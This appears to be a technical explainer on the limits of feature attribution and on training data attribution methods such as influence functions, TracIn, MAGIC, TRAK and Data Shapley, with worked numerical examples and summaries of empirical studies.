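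A smooth model permits firm conclusions from its gradient if the user knows how fast the slope can change. Suppose a model outputs 8 at x = 4, its slope there is 2, and the slope changes by at most 1 for each unit of x. If x increases by s, the new output must lie between

8 + 2s − s²/2 and 8 + 2s + s²/2

For an increase of 0.5, the range is 8.875 to 9.125. For an increase of 4, it is 8 to 24, so a rise is no longer guaranteed. The gradient is therefore useful for small changes to the input, and the bound shows how small they must be.

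The person who receives the explanation also needs to know the bound, but explanations rarely come with one. Günther and colleagues suggest instead reporting a distance within which the gradient changes only slowly. This makes the gradient informative even if it could change quickly elsewhere.

Every real decision tree has a limited depth, so a lender can make SHAP informative by stating the limit. But the guarantee may be weak, because a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million outputs, and the proof shows that the scores restrict its predictions only for samples of about that size. Günther and colleagues treat being informative as a minimum requirement and do not measure how much an explanation reveals. They also grant that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

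### Two training sets, one line

Limits on complexity help only with questions about the model. They do not help with questions about its training data, because a feature score is a calculation on the finished model, and different training sets can produce the same model. The model in this example draws a line through the origin, so it has a single parameter, the slope θ. It learns from one of two training sets, written as pairs (x, y):

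- Set A: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6)
- Set B: (1, −4), (2, 4), (3, 8)

Training chooses the slope with the smallest total squared error, which is

θ̂ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

The slope is (2 + 8 + 18)/14 = 2 for set A and (−4 + 8 + 24)/14 = 2 for set B, so both sets produce the model y = 2x, which outputs 8 at x = 4.

The explanations are identical too. The gradient is 2 in both cases. The mean input is 2 in both sets, so SHAP compares the output of 8 with an output of 4 and gives x a score of 4. LIME may take typical values and ranges from the training data, but the x values are the same in both sets, so with the same settings and random seed it draws the same copies and fits the same formula.

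Removing a training example and fitting the line again gives very different results for the two sets:

| Example removed | Set A: slope | Set A: output at x = 4 | Set B: slope | Set B: output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The one at x = 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.46 | 9.85 |
| The one at x = 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The one at x = 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

In set A, no single example makes any difference, because the other two lie on the same line. In set B, the leave-one-out effects are 1.85, 0 and −4.8. A little algebra gives the effect of removing example i from either set:

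change in output at x = 4: 4xᵢ(2xᵢ − yᵢ) / (14 − xᵢ²)

The two sets differ only in the term 2xᵢ − yᵢ, the gap between the line and the example. No feature score uses this gap, because the scores are calculated from the line and the inputs, without the labels. The effect of removing an example also depends on its x value. In set B, the example at x = 1 is 6 below the line and the one at x = 3 is only 2 above it, but removing the example at x = 3 changes the output more.

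No rule can convert feature scores into leave-one-out effects, because it would receive the same scores for both sets and so give the same answer, but the correct answers differ. Adding the scores for every other possible input would not help, because those also match. Even the complete formula, y = 2x, would not be enough, although the model is simple and SHAP describes it perfectly.

The scores carry some information about the training data as a whole. Given inputs of 1, 2 and 3, a slope of 2 implies that the labels satisfy y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃ = 28, but infinitely many sets of labels satisfy this equation.

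The small lender's records have the same ambiguity. Its model predicts a 25% risk of default for newcomers to a job because 10 of the 40 newcomers in the records defaulted. There are almost 848 million ways to choose those 10, and all of them produce the same model and the same SHAP scores. The scores therefore cannot show whether deleting a particular newcomer's record would lower or raise the applicant's predicted risk.

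### Do large networks keep traces of their data?

Different training data can lead to almost the same network, even though a network with millions of parameters may retain much more about its examples than a slope does. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show this with standard models and data sets in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each step depends only on a batch's average gradient. One can therefore replace the examples in each step with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient and still end up with nearly the same parameters.

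Thudi and colleagues consider people who ask a company to delete their data and remove its effect on a model. The company could leave the model unchanged and present a plausible training history without those people's records. They conclude that nobody can prove from the final parameters whether a model learned from a particular record, and that an auditor must examine the training process itself. A lender that deleted its records after training could still use SHAP with a few typical applications as background, but it could no longer work out what each customer's record had contributed to the model.

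Exact matches are much rarer than approximate ones. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies which data can stand in for other data within a given error. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the set of such data shrinks roughly in proportion to the error allowed. In the example of the line, infinitely many labels give exactly the same slope, but they form a plane in three-dimensional space, which a random choice of labels would almost never hit. The argument from two training sets is therefore exact for small models, but for large networks the evidence supports only an approximate version. Even the approximate version is a serious problem for anyone who reads scores in the usual way, because very small differences between scores would have to indicate large differences in influence.

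Some researchers have recovered training examples from a network's parameters. The method in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) relies on a theorem about certain networks that classify inputs into two groups, labelled 1 and −1. After enough training, their parameters θ approximately satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where Φ is the network's output, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and λᵢ is a weight for training example i. The attacker searches for inputs and weights that satisfy this equation. According to *Data Reconstruction* (2026), such searches have recovered a large fraction of the training examples, and networks trained on fewer examples are more vulnerable.

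Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the equation alone does not identify the training data. In a two-layer network, one can often split an example into two, shifted in opposite directions, or merge two similar examples into one, and the new set satisfies the equation as well as the original did. If the training examples do not vary in every possible direction, these alternative sets can be arbitrarily far from the true one. In one experiment, the researchers searched for the training data from different starting guesses and reached almost equally good solutions, but how far these were from the real examples depended on the guess. These results show that an attacker who has only the parameters cannot tell which solution is real, but they do not prove that training on any of the alternatives would have produced the same network.

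The missing knowledge can be basic, such as the range of values that pixels can take, so the method remains a threat to privacy. Its results still need checking, because a realistic picture may not come from the training set, as *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) warns. The method uses prior knowledge of the data and all the network's parameters, whereas feature scores contain far less information, typically one number per feature for one input.

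*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) shows that an input's feature scores can help an attacker guess whether that input was in the training set. When a gradient explanation's scores vary widely across features, the input is more likely to lie near a decision boundary, and inputs the model did not train on are more likely to lie there. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that a classifier trained on all the scores works slightly better than an attack that uses only their variance. Integrated gradients and LRP generally reveal less than plain gradients.

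This is the best evidence that a score can carry traces of individual examples, but it does not give a way to measure their influence. The attacker has to know what variance is typical of training examples, which a single explanation does not show. The attack also tests only whether the explained input was in the training data, not how much any record affected the output. In set A, all three examples were in the training data, but removing any one leaves the output at 8.

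### Comparing explanations after retraining

Another way to connect scores with training data is to remove a record, retrain the model and recalculate the scores. For set B, with the baseline fixed at x = 2, the SHAP score at x = 4 changes from 4 to 4.92 without the first example, stays at 4 without the second and falls to 1.6 without the third. These changes show which examples matter, but they come from retraining, which requires the records, their labels and the training procedure. The outputs in the table already show the same thing without SHAP. Comparing scores is more useful in a model with many features, where it can show which feature's contribution to the prediction changed when a record was removed.

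In larger models, the comparison must also allow for random differences between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public data sets and found that feature rankings were unstable across random seeds in 68% of them, even though the training data were the same. A ranking that changes after someone deletes a record might therefore have changed anyway. Separating the effect of the deletion from that of randomness requires retraining several times with the record and several times without it.

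*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be right about each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any fixed order is wrong about one of them. Averaging the scores over at least 25 models reduced reversals to less than 1%, but it leaves interchangeable features tied. The averaged scores also describe a group of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

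*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) presents a method for finding the training examples that most affect an explanation. The method builds on Data-SHAP, which divides credit among training examples instead of features. The explanations are recommendations to people who received an unfavourable decision, and the researchers measured how much effort the recommendations would take to follow. Removing the examples the method identified made the recommendations substantially easier to follow, or reduced the difference in effort between two protected groups, without much loss of accuracy. When ordinary Data-SHAP achieved similar reductions, accuracy fell much further, which suggests that the examples that make recommendations hard to follow are different from the ones that make the model accurate.

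## Estimating which training examples mattered

With three examples, anyone can remove each in turn and refit the line. A developer with millions of examples cannot do this, and an outsider who has only the finished model cannot retrain it. Training data attribution methods instead estimate an example's effect. The effect of leaving an example out from the start can differ from the effect of removing it after training, so one has to decide which to estimate before choosing a method.

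### Retraining or further training

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct method. It scores each training example k by its leave-one-out effect on f(q), where q is the query, the input whose output needs explaining. For set B and the query x = 4, the scores are +1.85, 0 and −4.8.

Scoring every example takes one training run per example. For Upstart's 100 million repayment events, at one hour per run, that would take more than 11,000 years of computing. Scoring a single record takes only one extra run, or several if training involves chance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, used this approach on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 512 short texts, then repeated that run 50 times, leaving out a different text each time.

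Many people who want to trace an output have only the finished model, for instance because they downloaded it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that they should ask how sensitive this model is to an example, since they cannot go back and find out what the example contributed. The proposed standard is further training:

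1. Start from the finished parameters and train a little more on all the data.
2. Start from the same parameters again and train for just as long without example k.
3. Subtract the first output from the second.
4. Repeat with the data in other random orders, and average the differences.

The first step is necessary because most networks are not trained to a minimum of the loss, so more training would change them anyway. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders, though 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. Further training requires the training data but not the original training procedure.

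Set B shows how much the answer depends on the amount of further training. The training in the table starts from the finished slope of 2 and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.01.

| Steps of further training | Change at x = 4 without the example at x = 1 | Change at x = 4 without the example at x = 3 |
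|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| 10 | +1.39 | −1.93 |
| 100 | +1.85 | −4.77 |

The two examples look equally important after one step, but after 100 steps the changes are almost the same as after retraining. With a neural network, further training might never come that close to retraining, because it starts from parameters that the missing example has already helped to set.

Further training also takes at least one run per example, so researchers approximate it. The simplest approximation, often called Grad-Dot, multiplies two gradients with respect to the parameters:

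Grad-Dot(q, k) = ∇f(q) · ∇ℓₖ

The first gradient is the direction to move the parameters to raise the output for the query, and the second is the direction to move them to raise the loss on example k. For set B, the output's gradient at x = 4 is 4, and the examples' gradients are x(2x − y), or 6, 0 and −6. The products are 24, 0 and −24. Multiplying them by the step size of 0.01 gives the first row of the table exactly.

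Wei and colleagues compared eight approximations with actual further training on four tabular data sets, one set of photographs and one of text. First-order methods such as Grad-Dot, which use only gradients, often matched further training well at first but less well as it continued, probably because the two effects start out equal and then grow at different rates, as the table shows. Influence functions, which also use curvature, gave steadier results but never matched further training as closely as the first-order methods did at their best. All the methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tables. First-order scores are therefore reasonable for small adjustments to a model trained on tables, but for larger networks no method in the comparison is a safe substitute for further training.

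*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reverses the procedure. It trains two copies of the finished model on the generated text, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much each one's loss differs between the two copies. For a very small step, the reversal makes no difference because the product of two gradients is the same in either order. Each query needs only two short training runs, however many training examples there are.

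### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning. The idea is to calculate what a tiny change in one example's weight would do, then extrapolate to removing the example. Let R(θ) be the total loss over all examples:

1. Give example k a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εℓₖ(θ).
2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero: ∇R(θ) + ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0.
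3. Write Δ for the distance from the old parameters θ̂ to the new ones. At θ̂ the gradient of R was zero, and over a short distance it changes by about HΔ. So HΔ + ε∇ℓₖ(θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the distance gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ̂).
5. Removing the example means setting ε to −1. Multiplying by the gradient of the output turns the change in parameters into a change in output.

The result is

influence(q, k) = ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

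H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the total loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples to the removal of one. If moving the parameters in some direction barely increases the loss on the other examples, removing one example can shift the parameters far in that direction.

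In set B there is one parameter, so H is a single number, 1² + 2² + 3² = 14.

| Example removed | Its gradient | Estimated change at x = 4 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 6 | 4 × 6/14 = +1.71 | +1.85 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 3 | −6 | 4 × (−6)/14 = −1.71 | −4.8 |

The first estimate is close, but the last is little more than a third of the true change. The formula uses the curvature of the full data, even though removing an example also removes the curvature it supplied. The example at x = 1 supplies only 1 of the 14 units of curvature. The example at x = 3 supplies 9, so removing it leaves only 5, and the true change is 4 × (−6)/5. Step 3 of the derivation ignores this loss of curvature, which is harmless for a tiny ε but not for a whole example.

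The estimate of −1.71 is exactly right for changing the third example's label from 8 to 6 instead of deleting the example. With that label, the example would lie on the line y = 2x, and retraining would lower the output at x = 4 by 1.71. Changing a label in this model does not change the curvature, so the formula is more reliable here for predicting the effect of correcting a label than the effect of deleting a record.

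Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimate by using the curvature that remains after removing each example. For linear models, this means dividing the estimate by 1 − hₖ, where hₖ measures how much of the curvature comes from example k. In set B, h is 1/14 for the first example and 9/14 for the third, and the corrected estimates are exactly +1.85 and −4.8. They also tested the correction on logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no labels, by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples from datasets of images, emails and sound recordings. The usual formula typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected estimate was close to it. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples.

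The correction can still fail for groups. Removing the first and third examples of set B together leaves the slope at 2, so the true change is zero. The uncorrected estimates add up to zero, but the corrected ones add up to −2.95. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that sums of corrected estimates are accurate when different examples affect largely separate directions in the parameters. That condition doesn't hold here, because the model has only one parameter and so all the examples affect the same direction.

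For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product H⁻¹∇f(q) once for each query. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product. EK-FAC, a later method, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using much smaller matrices.

The derivation also assumes that training found a unique best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Users commonly add a constant, known as damping, to the curvature to keep the calculation stable. Wei and colleagues conclude that, for networks, the formula is better understood as an approximation to further training than to retraining. The formula can still find useful examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that, in language models, the top-ranked texts are relevant on average, though they do not always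 have the property under investigation.

### Tracing the steps of training

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does not imagine removing anything. It adds up how much the loss on the query fell each time training used example k:

TracIn(q, k) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ_q(θₜ) · ∇ℓₖ(θₜ), over the steps t that used k

Here ηₜ is the step size and θₜ the parameters at step t. If the steps are small and each uses one example, all the examples' scores add up to approximately the total fall in the query's loss during training. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the formula's predictions for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

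Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, but they often save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. The practical version of TracIn adds up the gradient products at a few of these checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. For the digit network, a checkpoint from the middle of training was more informative than the last, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were small.

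Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked each training example by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking. When the examples were ranked with influence functions instead, fewer than half of the wrong labels were in the top fifth, although this comparison used only the last layer of the network.

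We can calculate the same sum for an output instead of a loss. Suppose training on set B starts from a slope of 0 and uses all three examples at every step, with a step size of 1/14. The first step moves the slope to 2. Every later step leaves it there, because the first and third examples push it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

| Contribution to the output at x = 4 | Example at x = 1 | Example at x = 2 | Example at x = 3 | Total |
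|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | −1.14 | +2.29 | +6.86 | 8 |
| Second step | −1.71 | 0 | +1.71 | 0 |
| Both steps | −2.86 | +2.29 | +8.57 | 8 |

These scores measure what an example added, so their signs are opposite to those of removal scores. The second example gets +2.29, although retraining without it changes nothing. It helped raise the slope from 0, but the other two would have raised it just as far without it. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain near copies, since removing one copy may have no effect even if the copies matter together.

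A drawback is that the scores keep growing after the model has stopped changing. Each extra step would add 1.71 to the third example's score and subtract 1.71 from the first's. The size of a score therefore depends partly on how long the developer trained the model.

### Differentiating through training

TracIn adds up the immediate effect of each step without accounting for how later steps change it. In the training run above, a step size of 1/14 takes the slope to 2 from any starting point, so the second step erases the examples' effects from the first. Only the second step's contributions remain in the finished model, and they match the influence estimates apart from the sign.

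A method called unrolling takes later steps into account. It treats the whole of training as one long formula and calculates how the final output would respond to a small change in the weight wₖ of example k:

∂f/∂wₖ = Σₜ (∂f/∂θₜ₊₁) · (∂θₜ₊₁/∂wₖ)

The first factor is the effect of step t on the final output, including its effects through all later steps. The second is the direct effect of the weight on step t. A computer works through the steps from last to first and needs the parameters at each one.

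Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the storage needed with an approximation called SOURCE. It divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. Six checkpoints were enough in their experiments. SOURCE also suits models trained in stages, such as a language model that first learns from general text and then from a narrower set of examples. Influence functions assume that the final parameters are the best ones for both sets of data, but the second stage may have made the model forget part of what it learned in the first. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that unrolling also does not require training to have reached a minimum.

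*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It saves some checkpoints and recovers the parameters at steps in between by rerunning training from the most recent one. It also keeps the starting values and the order of the data fixed, so its estimates concern one specific model, while most other methods estimate what would happen on average if the developer trained a new one. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method on CIFAR-10 by retraining many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training images. MAGIC's predictions of the loss had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods.

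MAGIC's derivative is exact, but its predictions of what removal will do are approximate because it extrapolates along a straight line from a tiny change in weight. Its predictions got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data. If training on set B runs until the slope settles, MAGIC's estimate for the third example is −1.71, no better than the ordinary influence function's. MAGIC works so well on CIFAR-10 partly because removing 1% of 50,000 images is a much smaller change than removing one example out of three.

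MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights must not make the derivative change abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out anything the model learned in those steps.

Each query needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the scores for many queries at once. The amount of computation matters less when a developer can express the goal as a single number. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to calculate how giving each recorded demonstration more or less weight would affect a robot's performance on a target task.

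### Retraining on random subsets

Instead of removing examples one at a time, a developer can train many models on random parts of the data and look for patterns in the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, do this as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets S of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
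3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

f(q; S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wₖ, over the examples k in S

The weight wₖ is the score of example k. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights, which sets many weights to zero. The method resembles LIME, but it removes training examples instead of parts of an input.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. A machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, so training all of them would take about a week. The same networks can be reused for every query. For networks trained on new random halves, the correlation between the predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99.

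The weights describe an example's effect when half of the other examples are missing, whereas leave-one-out scores describe its effect when all the others are present. The weights also describe the average model that the training procedure produces, so an applicant who wants to know about the particular model that rejected her would instead learn how models trained the same way behave on average.

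TRAK, introduced by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), aims for similar accuracy with only a handful of models. It calculates the gradient of each model's output for every training example and compresses it with a random projection, which replaces millions of numbers with a much shorter list. TRAK then treats these lists as the features of a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect since 1981. For a single model, the score is

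TRAK(q, k) = φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φₖ · (1 − pₖ)

where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ contains those of all the training examples, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example k. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian but is small enough to invert. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty gets a score close to zero.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on an image task and a text task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging over several models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it approximated further training poorly when it used only one model.

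### Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies the rule behind SHAP to training examples, which join the training set in every possible order:

φₖ = average over orders of [V(examples before k, and k) − V(examples before k)]

V is usually the performance of a model trained on the given examples, so Data Shapley usually measures how valuable a record is overall. V can also be the model's output for one query. The table uses the output of set B at x = 4 and assumes that a model without any training data outputs 0.

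| Score for the example's presence | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | −7.19 | +5.73 | +9.46 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, sign reversed | −1.85 | 0 | +4.8 | 2.95 |

The Shapley scores add up to the output, which is useful for dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data. *Data Shapley* (2019) derives the formula from fairness conditions that leave-one-out scores do not meet. But Shapley scores depend heavily on training sets that nobody would use. The first example gets −7.19 largely because a model trained on it alone would have a slope of −4 and output −16. The leave-one-out score is better for finding out how deleting that example would change the existing model.

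Exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, and no fast exact method is known for the general case. Developers therefore usually sample the orders at random. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by ignoring examples that cannot affect the query. The small lender's prediction for a newcomer depends only on the 40 newcomers in its records, so there are 2⁴⁰ relevant subsets instead of 2²⁴⁰. That is still about a trillion, so for cases like this the method combines sampling with reuse of models already trained. Ignoring examples works best for decision trees and for models that compare a query with its nearest neighbours. It works less well for ordinary neural networks, because any training example can change parameters that every prediction uses.

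### What each method requires

All of these methods need the training data. The table lists what else they need and the scale at which researchers had used them by late 2026.

| Method | Other access needed | Main cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Training procedure | One training run per example | 7 billion parameters, for 50 examples |
| Grad-Dot | Final parameters | One gradient per example and per query | 110 billion parameters |
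| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Final parameters | The same gradients, plus the curvature | 110 billion parameters |
| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | Gradients at every checkpoint | 4 billion parameters |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and details of training | Gradients and curvature for every segment | 4 billion parameters |
| MAGIC | A training run that one can repeat exactly | Three to five training runs per query | 2 billion parameters |
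| Datamodels | Training procedure | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Small image networks |
| TRAK | Several trained models | Gradients for every model | 4 billion parameters |
| Data Shapley | Training procedure | Training runs on a large number of subsets | Small models, such as decision trees |

The figure of 110 billion comes from Liu and colleagues, who used four high-end graphics processors. They tested speed on 512 training texts, so their result does not show that anyone can search the whole training set of such a model at reasonable cost. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom used a language model with 2 billion parameters but trained only a small set of added parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which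 introduced the underlying calculation, also used models with no more than 2 billion parameters.

The best choice also depends on the number of queries. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took much longer. But MAGIC's computing time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of the other two hardly changes. A lender investigating one disputed refusal could use MAGIC if its model trains smoothly and it has kept a full record of the training run. To check thousands of decisions, it would need an approximation that is faster at that scale, such as TRAK or EK-FAC.

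### Similar examples and influential examples

Searching for the training examples that most resemble the query takes much less computation than any of these methods. The search can compare the inputs themselves, the words they share, or the numbers a network computes from them internally. It does not measure the effect of the examples it finds on the output.

A search that compares inputs gives the same ranking for set A and set B, because in both sets the example closest to x = 4 is at x = 3, followed by those at x = 2 and x = 1. But removing any one example from set A has no effect. In set B, removing the most distant example has an effect, even though removing the second-closest does not. Like a feature score, the ranking doesn't use the labels. It also doesn't measure how well the rest of the data would make up for a missing example.

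A training example that closely resembles the input can even make the model less confident in its output. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at its prediction for a picture of a 7. Comparing pixels, without using the curvature, made every 7 in the training data appear to support the correct answer. The influence function showed that some of them made the model less confident that the picture was a 7.

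Training examples that resemble the query often do matter. In the datamodels for CIFAR-10, the training images with the largest positive weights tended to look like the query and belong to the same class. A developer can therefore use a similarity search to find candidates and then estimate their effects. Search may also be the better tool for finding documents that state a particular fact. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, did better at this task than most gradient methods. A lender that uses search to show an applicant the most similar past customers should describe them only as similar customers.

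## Testing the estimates of training influence

Influence functions, TracIn and similar methods are suited to tracing an output back to training examples, but their scores are estimates. Researchers can test them by removing examples and retraining the model. In such tests, the scores often identify relevant examples but can predict the effect of removing an example poorly.

### Early doubts about influence functions

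Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence functions worked for a small image network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined whether the method also worked for larger networks. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. They then removed influential examples one at a time, trained the network further, and compared the actual effects with the estimates.

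The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

Basu and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger image networks, using the 40 training examples with the highest scores. They did this for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

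| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were generally worse for the deeper networks, and they depended heavily on the test image. Even in the small network, they were accurate only for the most influential examples. For examples with ordinary scores, the correlation was much lower.

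On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But we can learn little about influence functions from this result, because the real effects were measured unreliably. Basu and colleagues measured each effect by removing one photograph and training for two more passes through the data. When they trained for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of a single photograph.

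### What influence functions estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are fairly accurate but answer a different question from the one users have in mind. They trace the gap between influence functions and retraining to five causes:

- **Starting point:** retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes small changes to the finished model.
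- **Damping:** the constant that users add to the curvature holds the parameters near their present values.
- **Unfinished training:** developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would change the model even with all the data.
- **Straight-line approximation:** the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight.
- **Approximate arithmetic:** software calculates the effect of the curvature only roughly.

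The first three caused most of the gap in all the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested. They therefore defined a quantity that already includes these three, the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it for example k, one starts from the finished parameters θˢ and finds the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ D(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θˢ(xᵢ)) − (1/N) ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far a prediction has moved from the finished model's, and λ is the damping. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data as they are, the second makes the model fit example k worse, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The result shows how the output would change if this model unlearned one example and otherwise stayed much the same.

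Suppose training on set B, the examples (1, −4), (2, 4) and (3, 8), stops early, at a slope of 1 instead of 2. The model then outputs 4 at x = 4. Removing the example at x = 2 and training to the end raises the output to 8. But training to the end with all three examples also gives 8, so the removal did not cause the rise. The proximal function, without damping, gives a slope of 0.6 and an output of 2.4, a fall of 1.6. The output falls because the removed example lies above the line y = x and was pulling the slope up. The influence formula estimates a fall of 1.14, which is much closer to the proximal function's result than to the rise of 4 from retraining.

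Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measures of an example's effect on the test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
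| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The comparison used only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, each removed from the training data, so the individual figures are imprecise. Even so, the proximal function gave the best match every time. For logistic regression, which has a single best set of parameters, influence functions also matched retraining well.

The proximal function is good enough for many purposes, such as finding wrong labels, but it does not show what the model would have been like if the lender had never had a customer's record. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets influence scores for large language models as Bae and colleagues do. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should choose the quantity they want before choosing how to approximate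 it.

### Retraining noise

Retraining does not give a single correct answer, because two runs on the same data produce different networks if they start from different random values or process the examples in a different order. The difference between two such runs can be larger than the effect of removing an example.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how consistent the effect of removing a training example is from run to run. They used two data sets small enough to test every training example against every test image. One had 150 training images of three digits, and the other had 500 training photographs. For each training example, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, and used the last five checkpoints of each. They then calculated a p-value, which is the probability of an average effect at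 least this large if the true average were zero. A value near 0 means the effect is consistent across runs.

| Data and source of randomness | Real leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting values | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits, data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs, starting values | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
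| Photographs, data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

These are averages over all pairs of training and test images. The real effect was usually consistent only on the digits with the starting values fixed. A steady score can also be misleading. For example, Grad-Cos, a version of Grad-Dot that ignores the length of the gradients, gave scores on the digits that hardly depended on the starting values, although the effects they were supposed to estimate did.

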